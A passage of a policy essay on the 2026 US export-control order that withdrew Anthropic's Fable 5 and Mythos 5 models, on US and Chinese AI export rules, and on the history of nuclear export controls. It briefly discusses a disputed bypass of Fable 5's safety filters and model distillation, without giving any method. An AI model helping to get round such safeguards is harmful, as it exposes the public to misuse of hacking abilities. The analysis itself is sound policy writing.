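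The government could still have had a reason to worry about what attackers might do next. Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, and only safeguards kept the public from using it. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Warner's account is second-hand and includes no details of the test, but an official who believed it would have treated any weakness in the safeguards as urgent.

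Anthropic answers that its filters deliberately block many probably harmless requests to leave a wide safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unlocked some of those requests but not the dangerous abilities the filters are meant to block. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal bypass that would unlock hacking help in general. Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what Amazon had found than about whether a narrow bypass made a broad one likely, and neither has published evidence on that.

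The alleged refusal is harder to assess. According to press accounts summarised by Christakis, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users and gave it ninety minutes. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mention such a request. Both sides could be describing the same conversation. Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to return a repaired Fable 5 to the public, so in ninety minutes the company could hardly have done anything except switch the model off. If Amodei declined to do that over a flaw he thought minor, Sacks could fairly call it a refusal, and Anthropic could still fairly say it was willing to fix the problem.

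### The report about China

Another explanation appeared within days. Officials reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). This claim comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

A fear of Chinese access would explain why Lutnick restricted both models, which the flaw in Fable 5 does not. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards did not make Mythos 5 any more dangerous. The same fear would also explain why he relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. But if a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos 5 through a partner's account, the obvious response would have been to find and close that account. Cutting off the other partners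 would have made sense only while nobody knew which account the group had used.

Some commentators suspected a political motive, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February after a dispute over military use of its models. The administration denied any connection, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by boasting that he had already thrown the company out of his department (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). A federal judge later ruled that the Pentagon's designation was retaliation for public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A divided appeals court, however, let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

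Those rulings concern a separate decision by another department. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request.

### The legal tool

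The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can issue a public rule listing what needs a licence, usually after letting companies comment. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter.

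Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, whereas a typical letter names a few suspicious buyers.

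Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Ghana or a bank in Canada, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use he feared. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a new AI model better, but it is still part of a law about exports.

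The choice of law may explain why the order singled out foreigners. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the administration probably wanted the models offline for everyone but had no quick legal way to do it. The US government has no legal power to recall AI software as it can recall an unsafe drug. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. Export control was available the same day, but it can only restrict foreigners.

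Christakis's reading fits the reported request for a voluntary withdrawal, which would have applied to Americans too, and the first two weeks, when nobody had the models. It fits the exemptions of 26 June less well, because from then on American organisations could use Mythos 5 while equally careful foreign ones could not. If Christakis is right, the government used a power over exports to carry out a domestic recall that Congress had never authorised. That would mean the order was not aimed at Europe, but it would make the order harder to defend in an American court.

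A rule about foreigners was also a poor way to stop criminals. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities on the black market. The rule applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers too, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw. Helen Toner of Georgetown University called the approach "totally untenable" in the long term, because American AI companies employ so many foreigners that they could hardly continue their research under it.

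### Does using a hosted model export anything?

The Commerce Department had to show that Anthropic exports something when foreign users access its models, whether they are abroad or in the United States. When a doctor in Accra asks Fable 5 to shorten a letter, the weights stay on the provider's server and only text crosses the border. When a foreign engineer in San Francisco does the same thing, not even text has to cross a border.

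In the engineer's case, the government relied on the deemed-export rule, which covers only the release of "technology" or source code. The Harvard essay questions whether answering a prompt is a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to a technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A user of Fable 5 does not see the model's weights, its source code or a description of how it works.

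The Commerce Department's best reply is that selling access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because users can copy the model through distillation. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models.

Existing rules on ordinary software weaken that argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. According to the Harvard essay, there is little reason to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly, since using them to copy a model is also laborious. A court could respond that distillation has become much easier than reverse engineering, but that would be a reason to change the rule in public.

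Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that already needed an export licence, the instructions might need one too. That could justify blocking dangerous answers. It could justify blocking all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, so the legal argument again depends on the disputed flaw. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

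In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

A letter covering only the weights would have been easier to defend in court, but it would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign employees, and ordinary users abroad could have kept using the models. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis of the June order was at least plausible, whereas the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The essay's description seems more accurate for hosted access, where Commerce would have had to persuade a court to depart from the department's own earlier explanations.

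### The lawsuit that ended early

A court nearly had the chance to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, had lost access to a model because of a rule about foreigners. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It said it would also seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime.

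Legion LegalTech's complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also invoked sanctions law, which protects the free flow of "informational materials" such as books and films. If a model's answers are informational materials, the government might have less power to stop them at the border. That protection comes from a different statute than the one Lutnick cited, so this was probably not Legion's strongest argument.

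Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", but the model had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. A judge might have asked how a company had come to depend on it so quickly, and a customer that had used a model for a year would have a better case.

The judge never ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Because no court has accepted or rejected its reading of the law, the government can send a similar letter again. Hoefer warns that individual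 enforcement decisions can build up into something like a general rule before anyone has openly proposed one.

### How the United States treated its allies

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Another official called an exemption for any country, even a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, "completely illogical" (New York Post, 2026, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*).

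That refusal makes some sense if the danger lay in Fable 5's safeguards, because a criminal in an allied country such as Britain could have exploited a flaw in them as easily as one anywhere else. The same reasoning doesn't apply to vetted users of Mythos 5, because the safety of giving them access depended on who they were. AISI lost access along with everyone else, even though it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain, got no exemption either.

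The G7 leaders were meeting in Évian, France, that week, and at the opening dinner on Monday 15 June several delegations discussed wider access with Lutnick. They considered a list of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. A White House official said the administration had an open line of communication with its allies. European leaders also met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the meeting did not address the order and was inconclusive.

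Lutnick's original rule restricted access by nationality, but after the exemptions of 26 June, access depended on which organisation employed a person. A French engineer working for an American company on the list could use Mythos 5, while a French engineer working for a French power company could not.

Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) points out that many foreign partners already had an earlier powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Economist reported that allied permissions to use Mythos "evaporated overnight", but Anthropic said the order covered only the two new models and that access to all its others would continue. On that account, foreign members of Project Glasswing could keep using the April model to look for flaws, so losing the improved versions was much less damaging than losing access to Mythos entirely.

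The order looks more like a reaction to one launch and one warning than part of a plan to end foreign access to powerful models. The government let foreign organisations keep their access to Mythos Preview, the first model to take over a complete simulated network in AISI's tests. If officials had simply wanted to deny foreigners any model that can hack, they would have restricted Mythos Preview too.

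Allies' trouble with access continued in September, when the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Fable 5 before its release in June and GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it had only required American authorities to review models before AISI did.

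A short American review before an ally receives a model is much milder than a ban, and it could be useful if the reviewers found a dangerous fault. But Britain's AISI, one of the few bodies able to confirm or dispute an American claim of danger, may then see a model too late to influence the release decision. AISI also does some testing for American companies, so the delay deprives them of an experienced tester.

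### What the government never published

Bloomberg made the text of the June letter public. The letter did not describe the danger, identify a test that Fable 5 had failed, set a standard that other developers could meet to avoid the same treatment, or give an end date. Anthropic says that even it initially received nothing in writing about the flaw. An American official anonymously told the Financial Times that repairing the bypass could end the stand-off, which gave the company something to aim for but was a poor substitute for a written condition.

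The administration had recently created another secret standard. Its executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government examine certain models before release, and officials were to use a classified threshold to decide which ones. RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets regulators demand information and test models but sets out those powers in a published law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, might have judged the flaw neutrally, but The Economist reported that the administration had just told the center to stop publishing its reports.

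A government facing an emergency can defend much of this silence. If officials believe that anyone with an account can turn a public model into a weapon, they can't spend months writing criteria. A detailed description of the flaw would tell attackers how to use it, and a fixed end date might encourage the company to wait for the order to expire instead of fixing the flaw. Ignoring a real threat could also do more harm than acting on a false alarm. A false alarm leaves users with an older model for a few weeks, while a real attack may reach systems that nobody can restore quickly. Christakis, who criticises how the government acted, thinks European authorities would also have felt pressure to act on a credible warning like Amazon's.

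This is a good argument for switching off Fable 5 on 12 June and investigating over the weekend, but it weakens with each day that follows. Giving Anthropic the evidence in confidence would have taught attackers nothing and might have sped up the repair. Officials could have briefed British intelligence in confidence too. They could have set a two-week limit that Lutnick was free to renew, which would have forced someone in government to review the evidence again without rewarding a company for doing nothing. They could also have published an early explanation in general terms, since Anthropic published one on the first day.

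Once the flaw was repaired, there was also much less need to keep it secret. On 30 June Anthropic described what Amazon had found, which other models could do the same, and how the new filter responded. It proposed four measures for judging a bypass: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily an attacker can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June flaw would score very low on the first. Anthropic, whose product had just been withdrawn, drafted the proposals with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the government did not have to accept them. But the government offered no public standard of its own. In a post on X, Lutnick said only that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to Republic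 World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

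## What reasons do the standing American and Chinese export rules give?

Standing export rules apply to every exporter in a country, whereas the June letter bound one company. Governments also publish these rules, so an official in Accra can compare the stated reasons with what the rules control. Outsiders know the letter's text only because somebody leaked it. The United States wrote a rule on model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and replaced it in November 2026 with a rule about chips. China has drafted a licensing requirement for weights and already makes exporters register.

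### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first American export control specifically for model weights. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

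The rule sorted the world into three groups. Companies based in 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive advanced chips and controlled weights without individual licences if they met certain conditions. Licence applications for about two dozen places, including China, Russia and Iran, were likely to be refused. The middle group contained everywhere else, including Ghana, India, Brazil and two of America's NATO allies, Poland and Portugal.

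Each country in the middle group was limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

In the official abstract of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS called the controls necessary to protect "national security and foreign policy interests". The administration also wanted to increase American "economic strength", according to a statement quoted in Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes a more conditional aim of keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying places and companies that accepted safeguards.

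A non-aligned state could accept that last reason, because it makes access depend on conduct. The rule partly applied this reasoning by letting data-centre companies in the middle group apply for approved status. But BIS had chosen the 18 favoured places in advance, so a company in Accra started with less access than an equally careful one in Rome.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Days earlier, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The Trump administration objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The rule's text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

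### Five countries and the risk of diversion

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American officials can still restrict a particular model by letter, as they did in June, but no standing export rule now applies specifically to model weights.

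The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. BIS fears that these companies will use American chips in foreign data centres to build models for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Diversion means passing the chips on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them.

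Under the 2025 rule, these five countries and Ghana were all in the middle group. Ghana no longer has a national limit, while the five need licences that Ghana does not. A government can reduce the risk of diversion, for instance by inspecting data centres and prosecuting smugglers, so basing restrictions on that risk is fairer in principle than using a list of favoured partners. But the rule's summary does not define a normal risk or explain how a country could leave the list. The Commerce Secretary may add countries, and BIS warns that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

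The evidence against the listed countries is mixed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. It does not name Brazil among these importers. Some of the chips probably did reach China, according to the article. But Chinese companies were also renting computing time in these countries, which appeared to be lawful, so high imports are weak evidence of smuggling. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited much of this renting since 2023, a position that many of the companies involved would not have expected.

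American policy towards China makes the reason harder to follow. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Officials can defend licensing some sales while trying to stop smuggling, because licensing lets them choose the buyer and attach conditions. But they can't treat every advanced chip in China as an intolerable danger while considering applications to sell some there.

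The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply when the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier only has to send BIS monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption has a security reason, because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also lets an American data centre in Malaysia buy chips at once while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. BIS says in its press statement that it wants the world to adopt American technology, and the exemption also serves that aim.

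Even with the exemption, WilmerHale points out, an American-owned data centre still needs a licence if it rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If BIS had cared only about helping American business, it would probably have exempted those rentals too. The United Arab Emirates has different terms, with an exception for deals that involve only companies the United States has approved in advance. Approving companies one by one is closer to judging their conduct than a rule for a whole country is, provided the companies can find out how to qualify.

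### The American review of new models

Most American policy on the models themselves is in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

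Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that its section on new models does not authorise requiring a licence to release one. This did not protect Anthropic ten days later, because the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. A foreign customer reading the order on 2 June would have had no warning that the government could cut off foreigners' access entirely.

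The order does not mention foreign users. It does not require trusted partners to be American, but it gives foreign organisations no way to become trusted partners. It directs officials to help critical services obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and its examples are "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". A rural hospital in Ohio can cite that provision when it asks for help, while the hospital in Ghana, whose defences may be equally weak, has to rely on the developer.

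A 30-day review is a mild safety measure. It delays hospitals in Ohio and Ghana equally, and it could reveal a dangerous fault before criminals find it. But having the NSA as reviewer is a problem for other countries. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking because it spies on foreign communications, and the order gives it an early look at models that can break into networks. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model and what it discloses, but these are terms between the government and the developer. Foreign governments cannot enforce them because the order creates no legal rights for anyone.

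The administration openly cites both safety and national advantage. The order promises a cybersecurity effort that improves both national security and "our global AI dominance". The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists protecting critical infrastructure and remaining the global leader in AI as aims. Both aims would support testing a model for hacking ability, but they would lead to different decisions about whether a vetted hospital in Ghana should get the model on the same day as one in Ohio.

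### China's Announcement No. 48

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

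The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The banned group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, according to Xie and Huang's Xinhua report, *The Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (2026). The distinction makes sense because defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do, and few legitimate customers need AI that writes malicious code.

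Public comments closed on 15 November. The licence requirements begin only when the revised catalogue takes effect, but exporters have had to register since 16 October. A Chinese company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. It must name the recipient, the destination, the purpose and the expected price. The duty also covers deals that were under way on 16 October. Companies are not asking for permission when they register, but officials can use the registrations to see who is seeking which technologies before they start granting licences.

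Suppose a Beijing developer agrees to install a private copy of a listed model on the Ghanaian hospital's servers. The developer has to register the deal during the interim period, and would need a licence under the proposed catalogue. Neither requirement applies if the hospital uses the same model through an API, an app or a website. The ministry's spokesperson explained that the test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. The rule on large models would also exclude small versions that run on a user's device, and a company that installs a model in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

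China's main stated reason is to prevent misuse of AI, especially attacks on critical infrastructure and government networks, which a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said could threaten both China and humanity. China also wants AI to stay under human control. The ministry adds that major economies already have export controls, according to its answers in ITHome's *Ministry of Commerce Responds on Adding AI to the Export Catalogue* (2026). That is a fair answer to an American complaint, but it gives a third country such as Ghana no reason to want either country's controls.

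The exemption for hosted access fits a concern about misuse, because the provider can still watch for attacks and close accounts. It also keeps foreign customers dependent on Chinese companies, so a state that feared dependence on American servers would have the same worry about Chinese ones.

China's treatment of open-weight models is harder to explain by safety alone. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, which is reasonable because nobody can take it back. But the ministry also promises automatic licences, granted more or less on application, to companies that want to publish restricted AI technology. A company could therefore need a full review to give a model to one hospital, even though it would get an automatic licence to publish the same model to the whole world.

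One explanation is that China values the influence and outside contributions that its open models attract. Officials would still learn of a release in advance through an automatic licence, and the ban on exporting malware generators would presumably remain. Even so, a government worried mainly about misuse would scrutinise a published model more closely than the hospital's copy, because criminals can get the published model too.

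The announcement's other entries increase the suspicion of a commercial motive. The announcement would also ban the export of technology for making some of the newest kinds of solar cell. The ministry says solar technology has growing uses in defence and space, and that it wants to protect national security "and interests". But a solar panel factory is a much less obvious danger than a program that writes malware, and China has a large solar industry to protect. This does not show that the AI entries are a pretext, but a foreign official has to judge each entry separately, because the government has put urgent dangers and valuable industries in the same document and given similar reasons for both.

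The ministry says the changes do not target any country. It also promises to support AI development in the Global South and to ease exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. These promises are more generous to poorer countries than anything in the American order. They also give non-aligned states a reason to join an organisation that China started, much as the AI Diffusion Rule rewarded governments that moved closer to Washington.

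Before the October draft, Mark Jamison interpreted reports of the Chinese plan as a decision to guard an advantage. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison 2026), he predicted that China would lose influence by hoarding its models, and he urged the United States to spread its own so widely that other countries came to depend on them. The draft was more open than he expected, at least for hosted and published models. His advice shows that a country can seek advantage by granting access as well as by refusing it.

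### The rules side by side

| | US chip rule, November 2026 | US executive order, June 2026 | China's Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Advanced chips, and computing power that foreign data centres rent out | Early government access to new models, if the developer agrees | Transfers of listed AI technology, including some model weights; not hosted use of large models |
| Threshold | Chip performance; for data centres, 12 million units of computing power | Hacking ability | Technical indicators for most entries, and function for tools such as malware generators |
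| Countries | Five named countries, other groups already under control, and any data centre serving companies from embargoed countries | None named | None named; easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Stated reason | Diversion to China, and military or intelligence use | Cyber defence and American leadership | Misuse, human control of AI and national security |
| Published criteria | For chips and computing power; the summary gives no measure of diversion risk | None for the threshold, which is classified | Draft scope in an annex |
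| Review | Comments until 19 January 2027; case-by-case decisions on data-centre licences | No legal rights for outsiders | Comments until 15 November 2026; a promise to update the catalogue |

China's draft gives outsiders more to examine about models than the American order does, because the draft lists technologies while the American threshold is secret. The American chip rule is detailed about hardware but vague about countries. Neither government offers excluded customers an independent body that could check whether the stated danger exists.

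### Do the thresholds measure danger or size?

The 10²⁶ threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule measured size. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for the control to apply. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is enough. The extra text might be medical journals, which would make the model more useful to a hospital but no better at hacking. A smaller model could become dangerous through distillation or special training and still be well below the threshold.

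A size threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and a regulator can check it without publishing instructions for an attack. Larger models also tend to be more capable, so the threshold would have excluded most harmless small ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above a similar threshold pose a serious risk, though a developer may try to rebut this. Regulators can then use size to choose which models to examine, and decide what to do about them based on evidence of danger.

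The AI Diffusion Rule made one adjustment for marginal risk. It did not control open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. This limit was sensible, but it compared models by general power rather than by particular dangerous abilities.

The November 2026 chip rule is also based on size, and its limit for data centres equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 750 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 30,000 would need about three months. A data centre just above the limit therefore couldn't train a frontier model that requires that much computation in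 any useful time.

BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on rented chips, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low limit makes it harder to split a large project into many small contracts. These are real reasons to set it low, but the rule then catches many ordinary business uses as well as military ones. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or videos because it does not consider them a similar threat. If a hospital group with a Chinese parent company rents enough computing power, it gets no such exemption for a system that writes discharge letters.

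The American executive order comes closest to measuring danger, because its threshold depends on what a model can do to a computer network. But the test is classified, so a foreign government can't tell whether the NSA set the threshold at taking over a national power grid or at finding a minor flaw in a website. Some secrecy is necessary, partly because developers could train their models to pass a published test. The NSA could still describe in general terms what kind of attack puts a model over the threshold.

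China's draft defines malicious code by its harmful function, but its entry on silicon for solar panels is based on industrial scale and applies to production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. A limit for large models could likewise be based on the number of parameters, which measures size, or on success in simulated attacks, which measures danger.

The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This could reflect a judgement about marginal risk, but it could equally reflect one about advantage, because an outdated technology no longer gives China a lead. If a technology became outdated in China but remained dangerous and hard to obtain elsewhere, a government concerned with safety would keep controlling it, while one concerned only with its lead would stop.

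## Why do non-aligned states distrust safety rationales, and what do they ask for?

To an official in Accra, the American and Chinese rules resemble the export restrictions that countries that make nuclear and biological equipment have imposed on safety grounds for half a century. Most developing countries had no part in writing those restrictions. The dangers were real, but the suppliers did not always apply their own rules evenly.

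### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two groups. The first is the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the treaty does not require them to disarm by any date. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material from power stations to bombs.

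In exchange, Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Members must also facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but the treaty does not specify what a supplier has to sell. A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or, with further processing, the core of a bomb. If a supplier refuses to sell one, it can say it is protecting the treaty, while a buyer that has accepted inspections can say the supplier is breaking it.

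India never joined the NPT. In May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its export guidelines in 1978. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* describes a memorandum that offered Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of advanced nuclear countries and a larger public conference. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage, and the countries that wanted to buy the technology did not take part.

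Nuclear export controls did a good deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, under American pressure, France abandoned sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea never built a bomb, but Pakistan did, with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that fifteen or more countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Export controls deserve only part of the credit, because alliances and inspections also discouraged countries from building weapons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that the group's guidelines have become the global standard for nuclear exports.

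Many developing countries still object to nuclear export controls. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded during the Cold War, has about 120 members, including India, Singapore, Ghana, Iran and North Korea. On 4 May 2026 Indonesia, speaking for the members that belong to the NPT, complained of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" and said that nobody should use nuclear safety and security as "a pretext or leverage" to deny developing countries peaceful technology (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). An excluded state could make almost the same complaint about AI. The complaint also suits members with something to hide, such as Iran, which kept an enrichment plant secret until 2002.

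Indonesia made the statement at a conference held about every five years to review the treaty. The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames the latest failure on a deadlock over Iran rather than on export controls.

### The exemption for India

From 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would not sell reactors or fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear material to inspection. India refused because it was using some of its material for weapons. The group exempted India anyway on 6 September 2008. Its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted the exemption by consensus, based on an American draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had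 opposed the exemption.

In return, India committed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, adopt the group's export rules and continue its pause in nuclear testing (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). Supporters could argue that inspecting some of India's reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. But India kept its weapons and its uninspected military reactors, while countries that had signed the NPT had given up the right to have either. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

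The American motive was broader than safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, President Bush had offered nuclear trade as part of a wider partnership with India. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and had not signed the treaty, asked for similar terms and did not get them. Pakistan's record was much worse, because Khan had sold bomb technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Safety and friendship could each explain why the group treated the two countries differently, so outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

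In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), India's prime minister welcomed the end of what he called a "technology denial regime". Within three years, the group barred sales of enrichment technology to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to The Hindu, India's foreign minister replied that the country's partners must "fully honour their commitments". India applied to join the group in 2016 so that it could help write the rules. But every existing member must agree to admit a new one, and China objected that India had not signed the treaty.

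### The dispute over biological exports

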